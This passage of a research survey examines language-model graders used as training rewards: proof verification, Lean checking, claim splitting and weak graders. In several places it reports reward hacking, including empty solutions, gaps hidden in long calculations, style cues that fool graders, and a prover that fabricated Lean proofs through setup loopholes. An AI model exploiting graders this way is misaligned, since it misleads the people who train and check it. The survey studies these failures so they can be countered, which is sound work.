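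Rewarding self-assessment can also encourage a model to write bad solutions, because they are easy to judge. *$V_1$* (2026), which trains one model both to write programs and to check them, warns that the model can collapse into writing empty solutions whose faults it can easily identify. In DeepSeekMath-V2, the large weight on the proof counters this, because an honest attempt with any chance of success earns more on average than an empty page. But if every proof in a group fails, their rewards differ only because of the self-assessments, and an empty page honestly scored 0 does as well as a serious attempt.

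Shao and colleagues report no run without the self-assessment term, so its contribution is unclear. However, on 31 problems shortlisted for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the DeepSeek grader scored the proofs the policy rated highest clearly above the policy's average proof.

### Automatic labels in the last two rounds

Training alternated between the grader and the policy. As the policy improved, its mistakes became harder to spot, and the grader needed new labels. Experts provided them at first. In the last two rounds, an automatic procedure replaced the experts:

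1. The grader writes several independent analyses of a proof.
2. If an analysis reports errors, several meta-verification passes vote on whether they are real.
3. The proof receives the lowest score given by any analysis, provided that enough analyses with that score survive the vote.
4. If no analysis contains a confirmed error, the proof receives 1. The procedure discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts.

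Repeating the analysis helps when errors are hard to notice. If one analysis has a 20% chance of finding an error, sixteen independent analyses will all miss it only about 3% of the time. But if the grader never recognizes a certain kind of error, a proof with that flaw receives a label of 1, and the next grader learns to accept such errors. Shao and colleagues say that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement, but give no figure.

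### One attempt compared with a long search

DeepSeekMath-V2's best-known results come from a search that uses the model many times per problem. The search starts with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each, 4,096 in all. In each round, the 64 best proofs are each paired with eight analyses, and the model writes a revised proof from every pair. The search stops after 16 rounds or when a proof passes all 64 checks.

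Human experts marked the final proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from IMO 2025, enough for a gold medal, and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. These scores measure the policy together with its own checking, which used an enormous amount of computation between them.

DeepSeek reports that DeepSeekMath-V2, in single attempts scored by DeepSeek's own grader, beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five fields of a set of 91 school competition problems. In an outside check by Qu and colleagues, with Gemini 3 Pro as the grader, DeepSeekMath-V2 averaged 57.9% of the marks on IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 olympiad-style problems, and 60.6% on Ma and colleagues' ProofBench. Gemini 3 Pro's own proofs scored 58.7% and 66.7%.

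### A four-billion-parameter proof writer

Qu and colleagues used a similar kind of reward to train QED-Nano, an open model with four billion parameters, compared with DeepSeekMath-V2's 685 billion. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each training problem. QED-Nano first learned to imitate proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2, then trained with GRPO on marks from 0 to 7 given by GPT-OSS-20B, another open model.

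| Stage | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench | IMO-AnswerBench (final answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.4% | 19.5% | 55.8% |
| After imitation | 39.5% | 33.3% | 57.5% |
| After GRPO | 40.0% | 44.9% | 67.5% |
| After GRPO, with a search | 56.9% | 62.6% | 76.5% |

GRPO added about 12 points on ProofBench and 10 on final answers, but almost nothing on IMO-ProofBench, where imitation had already doubled the score. With the search, the small model matched single attempts by DeepSeekMath-V2, but this required generating about 22 times as much text.

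To choose a grader, Qu and colleagues compared graders' marks after subtracting each problem's average mark, as GRPO does with rewards. GPT-OSS-20B's adjusted marks still differed from Gemini 3 Pro's by 1.2 points on average, on a 7-point scale. An error of that size can easily reverse the ranking within a group of similar proofs.

### Agreement with human graders

Human experts sometimes disagree about proofs, so the standard for a model grader is how closely experts agree with one another. Ma and colleagues had experts mark 435 model-written proofs. When more than one expert marked the same proof, their marks were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. OpenAI's o3, given a marking scheme and a reference solution, came within one point of the experts on 76.5% of proofs. Without either, it did so on 49.5%, and its marks were 0.9 points too high on average. Combining several runs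 reduced the average error to 0.926 points.

This accuracy helps a lot when the grader only has to choose among proofs. From 16 proofs per problem, Ma and colleagues' grader picked ones that averaged 4.14 points, compared with 2.48 for a simple pass-or-fail grader and 4.62 for the best possible choice. But none of those proofs came from a policy trained with the grader as its reward.

Later tests also find a gap between models and people, although its size varies:

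- Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors in 48 solutions to USAMO problems. Two experts agreed with each other better than any of 20 models agreed with the experts' marks.
- *RealMath-Eval* (2026) uses solutions written by students. Pairs of human graders gave exactly the same mark 82% of the time and never disagreed severely. Every model tested misjudged at least 26% of the solutions severely.
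- In *GTBench* (2026), which covers graph theory, two experts agreed about as well with a model as with each other, with kappa values around 0.5 to 0.6 in both cases.

For training, the kind of mistake matters as well as the number. These are some of Kong and colleagues' results for the 888 proofs:

| Grader | Sound proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Flawed proofs rejected for a correct reason |
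|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.2% | 38.7% | 32.0% |

These proofs are harder to judge than most, because Kong and colleagues chose ones that a model grader had judged inconsistently. Most of the flaws that GPT-5.5 missed were either reasoning errors, such as unjustified leaps, or incomplete arguments.

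A grader's false acceptances do the most damage on problems that the policy rarely solves. If one proof in ten is sound and the grader has GPT-5.5's error rates, about three quarters of the proofs it accepts would be unsound, and GRPO would reinforce them as strongly as the sound ones.

Kong and colleagues reduced this problem by running their trained grader eight times and accepting a proof only if all eight runs judged it correct. On the held-out proofs, this grader rejected 85.0% of the flawed ones, up from 77.0% with a single run, and accepted 79.4% of the sound ones, down from 81.4%. In the example, the share of accepted proofs that are sound would rise from 28% to 37%. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) likewise finds that requiring a unanimous vote makes acceptances more reliable, while a majority vote accepts more of the sound proofs.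 It also finds that open models can match frontier models on pass-or-fail verdicts at 1% to 10% of the cost.

### How a proof earns credit for a gap

A proof can hide a gap from a grader inside a long computation. For a geometry problem from IMO 2025, QED-Nano with a search produced a long coordinate calculation. It skipped major steps with the remark that a "straightforward (though lengthy)" simplification would supply them, and it used D for a point and later for a number. Gemini 3 Pro gave the proof 7 points, while the human evaluator gave it 0.

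Another proof relied on a function being convex when it isn't. To show convexity, it computed the first derivative and called it the second. The search includes a checking step, which apparently missed the error.

The marking scheme can also be flawed. For the hardest problem of IMO 2025, it gave a point for restating the question in terms of permutations, which the evaluator considered too trivial to earn it. If all the proofs in a group fail, such a point can determine which of them GRPO reinforces. The most common serious mistake by the graders in *RealMath-Eval* was similar. When a student made a calculation error, they gave partial credit for reasoning the student had not supplied.

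Qu and colleagues found no clear evidence that QED-Nano had learned to exploit graders, and they note that other models often tried similar calculations on the geometry problem. But their evaluator compared human marks with Gemini 3 Pro's, while the reward had come from GPT-OSS-20B. A trick that worked only on GPT-OSS-20B could have gone unnoticed.

Graders may also respond to style. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) describes a rule that ignores the mathematics. It rejects every proof for a problem containing the word "triangle", and accepts any other proof only if it contains a row of three hyphens. On one set of human-labelled proofs, this rule judged 65% correctly, more than GPT-4.1 did. The rule worked because models often fail at geometry, and because OpenAI's reasoning models,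 which wrote more of the correct proofs, often separated sections with hyphens.

They then trained a grader with 30 billion parameters on proofs from the same collection. On a different set of contest proofs, training raised the share of accepted proofs that were correct from 23% to 54%. They also gave the grader solutions to 19 hard problems with known answers. Half of these solutions reached the right answer. Among the solutions the grader accepted, the share with the right answer was 60% before training and 63% after, so more than a third were still certainly wrong. Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that the grader had learned to detect missing justifications and other features of presentation but had improved little at checking the mathematics.

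### ProofVerifier and LeanPRM

Training a better grader requires many labelled proofs, and expert labels are expensive. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *ProofVerifier* that labelling their 20,904 proofs by hand would take at least 1,200 hours. Instead, they had three models give five verdicts on each newly generated proof and kept only the proofs on which all the verdicts agreed. People then checked samples from each combination of problem source, writing method and model, and discarded 12 of the 30 combinations. This took less than 100 hours, and the labels in the remaining combinations matched human verdicts 94.3% of the time.

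The largest of the resulting graders, with 32 billion parameters, reached 82.4% accuracy on 238 proofs labelled by people, up from 72.5% before training. The version with eight billion parameters reached 76.8% but was strongly biased towards accepting proofs. Its results for different kinds of error imply that it accepted about 90% of the sound proofs and rejected only 57% of the flawed ones.

Yang and colleagues rewarded only the final verdict, so a grader could earn the reward half the time by guessing. With GRPO's usual weighting by length, the graders' reasoning shrank almost to nothing while the reward still looked good. With a weighting that favours long texts, the reasoning became rambling and repetitive. A mixture of the two weightings kept the length stable. A separate model cancelled the reward for garbled or looping reasoning, which appeared in 0.6% to 2.0% of outputs in one sample.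 Without this filter, a severe decline often followed within five to ten training steps of the first signs of such text.

*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) obtained labels for single steps from Lean, a language in which a program checks every step of a proof. A Claude model wrote each step in both ordinary language and Lean, without being shown whether the Lean version passed. Steps before the first failure were labelled correct, and all later ones incorrect. A second model call discarded failures caused only by the formal notation. This produced 10,634 labelled proofs without human annotators.

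The grader has four billion parameters and reads only the ordinary-language version. Training raised the share of held-out proofs on which it judged every step correctly from 48.2% to 74.7%. The same training with human labels from PRM800K reached 60.3%. Four commercial models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored between 71.7% and 80.3%. The small grader was much further behind on olympiad proofs marked by people, scoring 66.4% compared with 85.4% for Fable 5.1.

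Lean checks the formal step exactly, but the resulting label on the ordinary-language step may be wrong. Another model reviewed 60 steps that the procedure had attributed to the two most common kinds of mathematical error, and judged 26 of them sound. Many were probably correct steps whose Lean version failed for technical reasons.

Neither project used its grader to train a proof writer. When Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues used their grader to choose among 16 olympiad proofs, it picked a correct one 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random choice. So a grader can get much better at labelling steps and still give little guidance on hard proofs.

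### Proofs that Lean can check

The policy can also write the whole proof in Lean, which removes the need for a model to judge it. *PhysProver* (2026) gives a reward of 1 if Lean accepts the proof and 0 otherwise. It also gives 0 to proofs containing commands such as the placeholder "sorry", which could earn a reward without completing the proof. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) uses Lean to reward individual steps as well as the whole proof, and counts every step after the first error as wrong.

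Lean checks long calculations in full, and confident wording does not affect its verdict, but the software around it can have loopholes. During the training described in *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), the share of accepted proofs rose sharply around step 80 because the checking setup let the policy add its own commands and definitions, which it used to produce fake proofs. The developers fixed the reward and resumed training from the same step, after which the cheating largely disappeared.

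A formal check also covers only what someone has stated formally. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) warns that a model asked to specify what a program should do can write a specification so weak that proving it is easy and pointless. Most mathematics is still written in ordinary language, and Ma and colleagues describe automatic translation into formal languages as brittle.

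Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues note that by October 2026, AI systems were writing long and difficult proofs, including solutions to long-standing open problems. They add that such proofs are becoming harder to check, especially for non-experts. If a proof is written in Lean, nobody has to trust a model's judgement of its steps, though people still need to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem. Lean does not check explanations of the proof in ordinary language, so these need a separate check.

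## Whether judging in parts works better than judging the whole

Designers who use a language model to grade answers have to decide whether to split each answer into parts. Grading the whole answer at once takes less compute and may catch problems that don't appear in any single claim. But factored evaluation, an older proposal from alignment research, is based on the expectation that small judgements are more reliable than large ones.

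### Claim checkers compared with factored evaluation

| | Factored evaluation, as Ought tested it | A claim checker such as VeriScore |
|---|---|---|
| Levels of splitting | Each question can lead to further questions | One: the answer becomes a list of claims |
| Choice of pieces | The judge decides what to ask | The same instructions apply to every answer |
| Who judges a piece | A new judge for each question | A separate model call for each claim |
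| What settles a piece | Further questions, until they are easy enough to answer | Search results |

Most graders stop after one level of checking because a web page can settle a question like someone's birth year. DeepSeekMath-V2 adds a second level, a meta-verifier that checks whether the errors reported by the grader are real. *Characterizing Deep Research* (Java, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2025) also scores nested claims. In its benchmark for research agents, a correct claim earns nothing if all the subclaims offered to support it are wrong. The paper uses this score to test finished systems, not to train them.

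Some methods also vary how they split. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) adapts the size of the pieces to the checker, and *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) trains the splitting model to suit the checker. DR Tulu adds rubric criteria after comparing the policy's answers. Other graders split the answer but judge the pieces together. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026), for example, trains an eight-billion-parameter grader to judge all the criteria in a single pass. This saves computation, but a mistaken impression of the answer can affect every verdict.

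Using outside evidence probably matters most. A checker that looks up a botanist can have more information than a policy that writes about the botanist from memory, even if the checker is the smaller model. But when the search finds nothing, the checker counts the claim as unsupported, whereas a judge in Ought's scheme could ask further questions, such as how many of the botanist's specimens a herbarium holds, who labelled them and when.

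Claim checkers are a working but shallow case of factored evaluation. They combine many small verdicts into a reward that changes what a policy writes, without a person judging the answers. The case is shallow because each small question usually has an answer that somebody has already written down. Choosing between two designs for a transit system, an example from Christiano and colleagues, doesn't reduce to questions of that kind.

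### What Binary RAR's ablations can separate

Binary RAR reduced hallucination more than a VeriScore reward did, without extracting any claims. But it also replaced a graded score with 0 or 1. Chen, Asai and colleagues tested both changes separately, which gives four combinations:

| | Grader extracts claims | Grader reads the whole answer |
|---|---|---|
| Graded reward | VeriScore's share of supported claims | Rating from 0 to 10 |
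| Reward of 0 or 1 | 1 if the VeriScore share reaches one half | Binary RAR |

Only Binary RAR both reduced hallucination and kept general answer quality. With the 0–10 rating, the policy learned to write in styles the grader favoured. The two-valued VeriScore reward lowered answer quality. Neither reading the whole answer nor using a two-valued reward was enough by itself.

The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of splitting, because the two-valued rewards differ in strictness. An answer with half its claims unsupported gets the full reward from the VeriScore version, while a single contradiction makes the Binary RAR reward 0. A fairer comparison would use a reward that extracts the claims and equals 1 only if the documents contradict none of them. The all-or-nothing reward that Wang, Yang and colleagues used comes close, but the ablations don't include it.

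The main comparison with VeriScore also differs in training length and in the evidence given to the graders. Chen, Asai and colleagues usually trained for 2,000 steps but stopped the VeriScore run at 1,000 to limit the damage to general ability. Binary RAR's grader received eight passages of up to 512 tokens for the whole answer, while VeriScore's received four passages of up to 256 tokens for each claim.

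Binary RAR still instructs its grader to check each factual claim in the answer against the search results. The grader does this within one model call and returns only an overall verdict. The method's success is therefore evidence against scoring claims separately and adding up the verdicts, but not against considering each claim.

Two rubric experiments from earlier sections support this reading. Gunjal and colleagues got their best results when the grader saw the whole rubric and gave a single rating. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a single score for the whole checklist did about as well as the paper's own grouped method. In both cases, the grader still had an explicit list of what to look for.

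### When splitting improves a verdict

Experiments on finished texts can better isolate the effect of splitting, because the texts stay the same. In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2024) had checkers decide whether a text was supported, either by judging it whole or by judging its claims and combining the scores. The checkers included AlignScore, the stronger MiniCheck and GPT-4o-mini. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on supported and unsupported texts. Chance is 50%.

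| Texts | Checker | Whole text | Split by VeriScore | Split by FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims from Wikipedia | AlignScore | 54.8% | 52.2% | 56.9% |
| Claims from Wikipedia | MiniCheck | 80.0% | 74.7% | 71.1% |
| ChatGPT answers | MiniCheck | 56.8% | 59.0% | 56.3% |
| ChatGPT answers | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 67.3% | 57.9% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that splitting tends to help weak checkers and hurt strong ones, although the last row shows that the method of splitting can matter as much. They explain the pattern as a trade-off. Smaller pieces are easier to judge, but every split and every search can introduce an error. Splitting pays off if

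accuracy on the pieces × (1 − E) > accuracy on the whole × (1 − e)

where E is the combined error rate from splitting and searching for the pieces, and e is the error rate of one search for the whole text. Suppose E is 15% and e is 5%. A weak checker that is right about 60% of whole texts and 80% of pieces improves from 0.57 to 0.68. A strong one that is right about 85% of whole texts and 90% of pieces falls from 0.81 to 0.77.

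Splitting can help more with longer texts. In another test, Hu and colleagues had GPT-4o split passages of one to nine sentences into a set number of claims. For single sentences, the F1 score fell from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine claims. For nine-sentence passages, it rose from 0.62 without splitting to 0.73 with six claims, then fell back to 0.62 with nine. The answers that claim checkers grade in training are often longer than this, which favours splitting, but checkers like VeriScore also extract more claims than there are sentences, which counts against it.

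Some of the harm comes from bad splits, which can be repaired. After a model corrected errors in FActScore's splits of the ChatGPT answers, GPT-4o-mini's balanced accuracy rose from 57.9% to 67.0%, slightly above its score on whole texts.

Splitting a claim also requires evidence that matches each subclaim. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting raised the F1 score by 0.06 on one dataset when each subclaim came with its own evidence. When the evidence for the whole claim was repeated for every subclaim, the score barely rose on that dataset and fell by 0.07 on another. VeriScore runs a separate search for each claim, so it should be closer to the first case.

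Strong checkers may need splitting less. *MiniCheck* (2024) found that splitting left GPT-4's accuracy almost unchanged while multiplying the cost by two to four. In *Think Right, Not More* (2025), the checker's several attempts at judging a numerical claim already covered different aspects of it. Adding subquestions lowered accuracy because some of them drew the model towards side issues.

A single verdict on a whole text can miss an error in one part. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes a medical claim with three parts, of which the evidence supports two and contradicts the third. A checker that judges the claim as a whole can accept it because the support for two parts outweighs the contradiction. Judging the parts separately catches the error only if one contradicted part is enough to reject the claim, since a majority vote would still accept it.

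All these results concern labels for single texts, such as "supported" or "unsupported". GRPO instead needs a score that ranks several answers to the same prompt. Under a strict verdict, a biography with one false claim and a biography with six both count as wrong, but counting the false claims separates them.

### Splitting the answer or the reference

Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, compared four ways of judging an answer against a reference text, each in a single model call. The model could split the answer into claims, split the reference, split both or split neither. It then labelled the answer supported, partially supported or unsupported, with missing content counting against it. These are GPT-4.1's accuracies on three sets of 400 answers:

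| What the model splits | Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | Incomplete explanations (ASQA) | Incomplete lists (QAMPARI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer | 97.8% | 56.5% | 92.8% |
| Nothing | 96.8% | 72.0% | 99.8% |
| The reference | 97.3% | 93.3% | 99.5% |
| Both | 98.0% | 80.3% | 98.8% |

GPT-4.1 recognized only 16% of the incomplete explanations as incomplete when it split the answer into parts, as a claim checker does, but 87% when it split the reference, as a rubric does. In Zhang's smaller tests, telling models to consider completeness didn't close the gap between splitting the answer and judging it whole.

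Splitting the answer was at least as accurate on misconceptions as judging it whole for all four models tested, and significantly more accurate for two. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy was 97.5% with splitting and 94.5% without. This makes sense because a misconception is a false claim in the answer, while an omission leaves no claim to examine.

Zhang built the test labels mechanically, and the incomplete explanations contained only the first half of the benchmark's short answers. When Zhang relabelled 60 answers by hand, nine of the incomplete explanations seemed acceptable because everything in them was correct. Under these looser labels, GPT-4.1 graded 54 correctly when it split the answer, 53 when it judged the answer whole and 51 when it split the reference. The differences are tiny, but their order is reversed from that under the original labels. The better method therefore depends on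 whether the reward should penalize omissions.

### Errors that no single claim contains

A text can tell a false story even when each of its claims is true. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) gives an example in which Amy's partner Mike was violent, and Amy left him and later spent an evening out with John. A text that describes the evening before the violence suggests that it provoked Mike. A claim checker would still give this text full marks because each event is supported.

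Zheng and colleagues' benchmark, MontageLie, contains 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. GPT-4o-mini broke each summary into events, a program shuffled them, and the model wrote a fluent text in the new order. The researchers then measured how often a checker scored the accurate summary higher than a shuffled one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

| Method | Average | Most shuffled | Least shuffled |
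|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore with GPT-4o-mini | 50.5% | 50.9% | 49.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini, whole text | 64.2% | 68.8% | 58.6% |
| DoveScore with GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 69.1% | 57.9% |

FActScore did no better than chance. The same model detected some of the changes when given the whole text, but missed many. Llama-3.3-70B, which Chen and colleagues used to check claims during training, reached 58.7% on whole texts. Newer models may do better.

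DoveScore, Zheng and colleagues' own method, still grades claim by claim but also checks the order of events. It separates events from descriptions that don't depend on time and checks both against the source. It then compares the order of the correct events in the text with their order in the source. Suppose a text has eight events and two descriptions, all true, and half of the 28 pairs of events are in the wrong order. Factual precision is 1, but DoveScore is 0.8 × 1 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6. With the order check, DoveScore did much better than FActScore but only one point better than reading the whole text, and it did slightly worse on the subtlest changes.

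Binary RAR's instructions list wrong chronological order and wrong causes among the errors to look for. A grader that sees the whole answer can at least try to find such errors, although Chen, Asai and colleagues did not measure how often theirs succeeded.

Claim-by-claim grading can also miss that an answer left out a necessary qualification. If a treatment helps only patients over sixty, an answer that says it "helps patients" may pass because a search finds patients it helped. Splitting an answer into claims can also remove qualifications it did contain. Hu and colleagues found that VeriScore tended to leave out context, including causes and contrasts, while FActScore more often broke simple facts into redundant or ambiguous pieces. *TriQua* (2026) keeps qualifiers attached to the basic fact in each claim, which preserves the qualifications the policy wrote but can't detect the ones it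 left out. A rubric can detect those omissions if its writer thought to require the qualifications.

Two claims can also contradict each other and both pass. If one museum gives Anna Keller's birth year as 1812 and another gives 1821, separate searches may support both years in the same biography. MontageLie doesn't test for this. Comparing every pair of claims would catch the contradiction, but an answer with 20 claims has 190 pairs. In factored evaluation, a judge could ask whether any of the dates conflict. A claim checker could do the same only if its designer added that question.

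Rubrics can also miss faults in the overall answer, as Mahmoud and colleagues found when the same judges compared medical answers with and without the rubric.

### Graders weaker than the policy

Factored evaluation is most valuable if it lets a judge oversee a system that knows more than the judge does. In Ought's experiments, the experts had read far more than the judge. In the factuality experiments, the grader had the advantage. Chen and colleagues checked an eight-billion-parameter policy with a 70-billion-parameter model, and Binary RAR used a 32-billion-parameter grader for policies with four or eight billion parameters. DeepSeekMath-V2's grader and policy share a base model, so they are closer in ability and neither is clearly weaker.

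Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, tested how much the choice of grader matters. They trained Qwen3 policies with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical, legal and financial rubrics, and had three frontier models score the results. Gemma 4 26B, an open model, came within one point of the best available grader on average, and its estimated grading cost was 98.8% lower than that of the frontier models. On the full medical test, the largest policy scored 0.45 with Gemma and 0.46 with the much more expensive Grok 4.20.

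Inexpensive graders didn't always work. When Qwen3-8B graded a policy that started from the same model, the policy ended below its starting score. On a fixed set of answers, though, Qwen3-8B had agreed with the frontier models about as well as Gemma 4 26B did, with an F1 score near 0.76. Testing a grader on fixed answers can't show how it will handle the answers a policy learns to write. Parameter count is also a poor measure of a grader's strength. LFM2 24B had an F1 score of only 0.54 on hard medical questions, and training against it left the smallest policy well below its starting score.

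Training worked better for DR Tulu, which used Qwen3-8B to grade a policy built on the same model, although that policy had first been trained to imitate GPT-5. A grader only as strong as the policy can therefore be enough, but it isn't always.

Other experiments give conflicting results on how much the choice of grader matters once the rubric is fixed. *QUBRIC* (2026) found that a 32-billion-parameter grader, a 235-billion-parameter grader and a Claude Sonnet model produced policies of comparable quality, although Sonnet favoured longer answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that the choice of grader meaningfully changed the trained policy.

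A very small grader can work if it is trained on a stronger model's verdicts. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier to predict from Qwen3-1.7B's internal activations whether GPT-4o would judge a criterion met. On held-out science answers, the classifier's macro-F1 score for agreement with GPT-4o was 0.84, compared with 0.44 when Qwen3-1.7B wrote out its verdicts.

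Training against this classifier raised a policy's rubric score from 0.232 to 0.643. An ordinary eight-billion-parameter grader raised it to 0.594 and took almost eleven times as long to grade. The classifier learned its standards from GPT-4o, so the result shows that a strong model's judgement can be compressed into a small model. It doesn't show that a weak judge can oversee a stronger policy without such help.

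None of these experiments trains a policy against a grader known to be weaker than the policy. Hu and colleagues' results give some reason to think splitting would help such a grader, since weak checkers gained most from it, but the gain was small. On the Wikipedia claims, the better of the two splits shown above raised AlignScore's balanced accuracy from 54.8% to 56.9%, while MiniCheck reached 80.0% without splitting. A direct test would train a large policy against a clearly weaker grader, once with claim-by-claim grading and once with whole-answer grading, and have people or stronger models judge the results.
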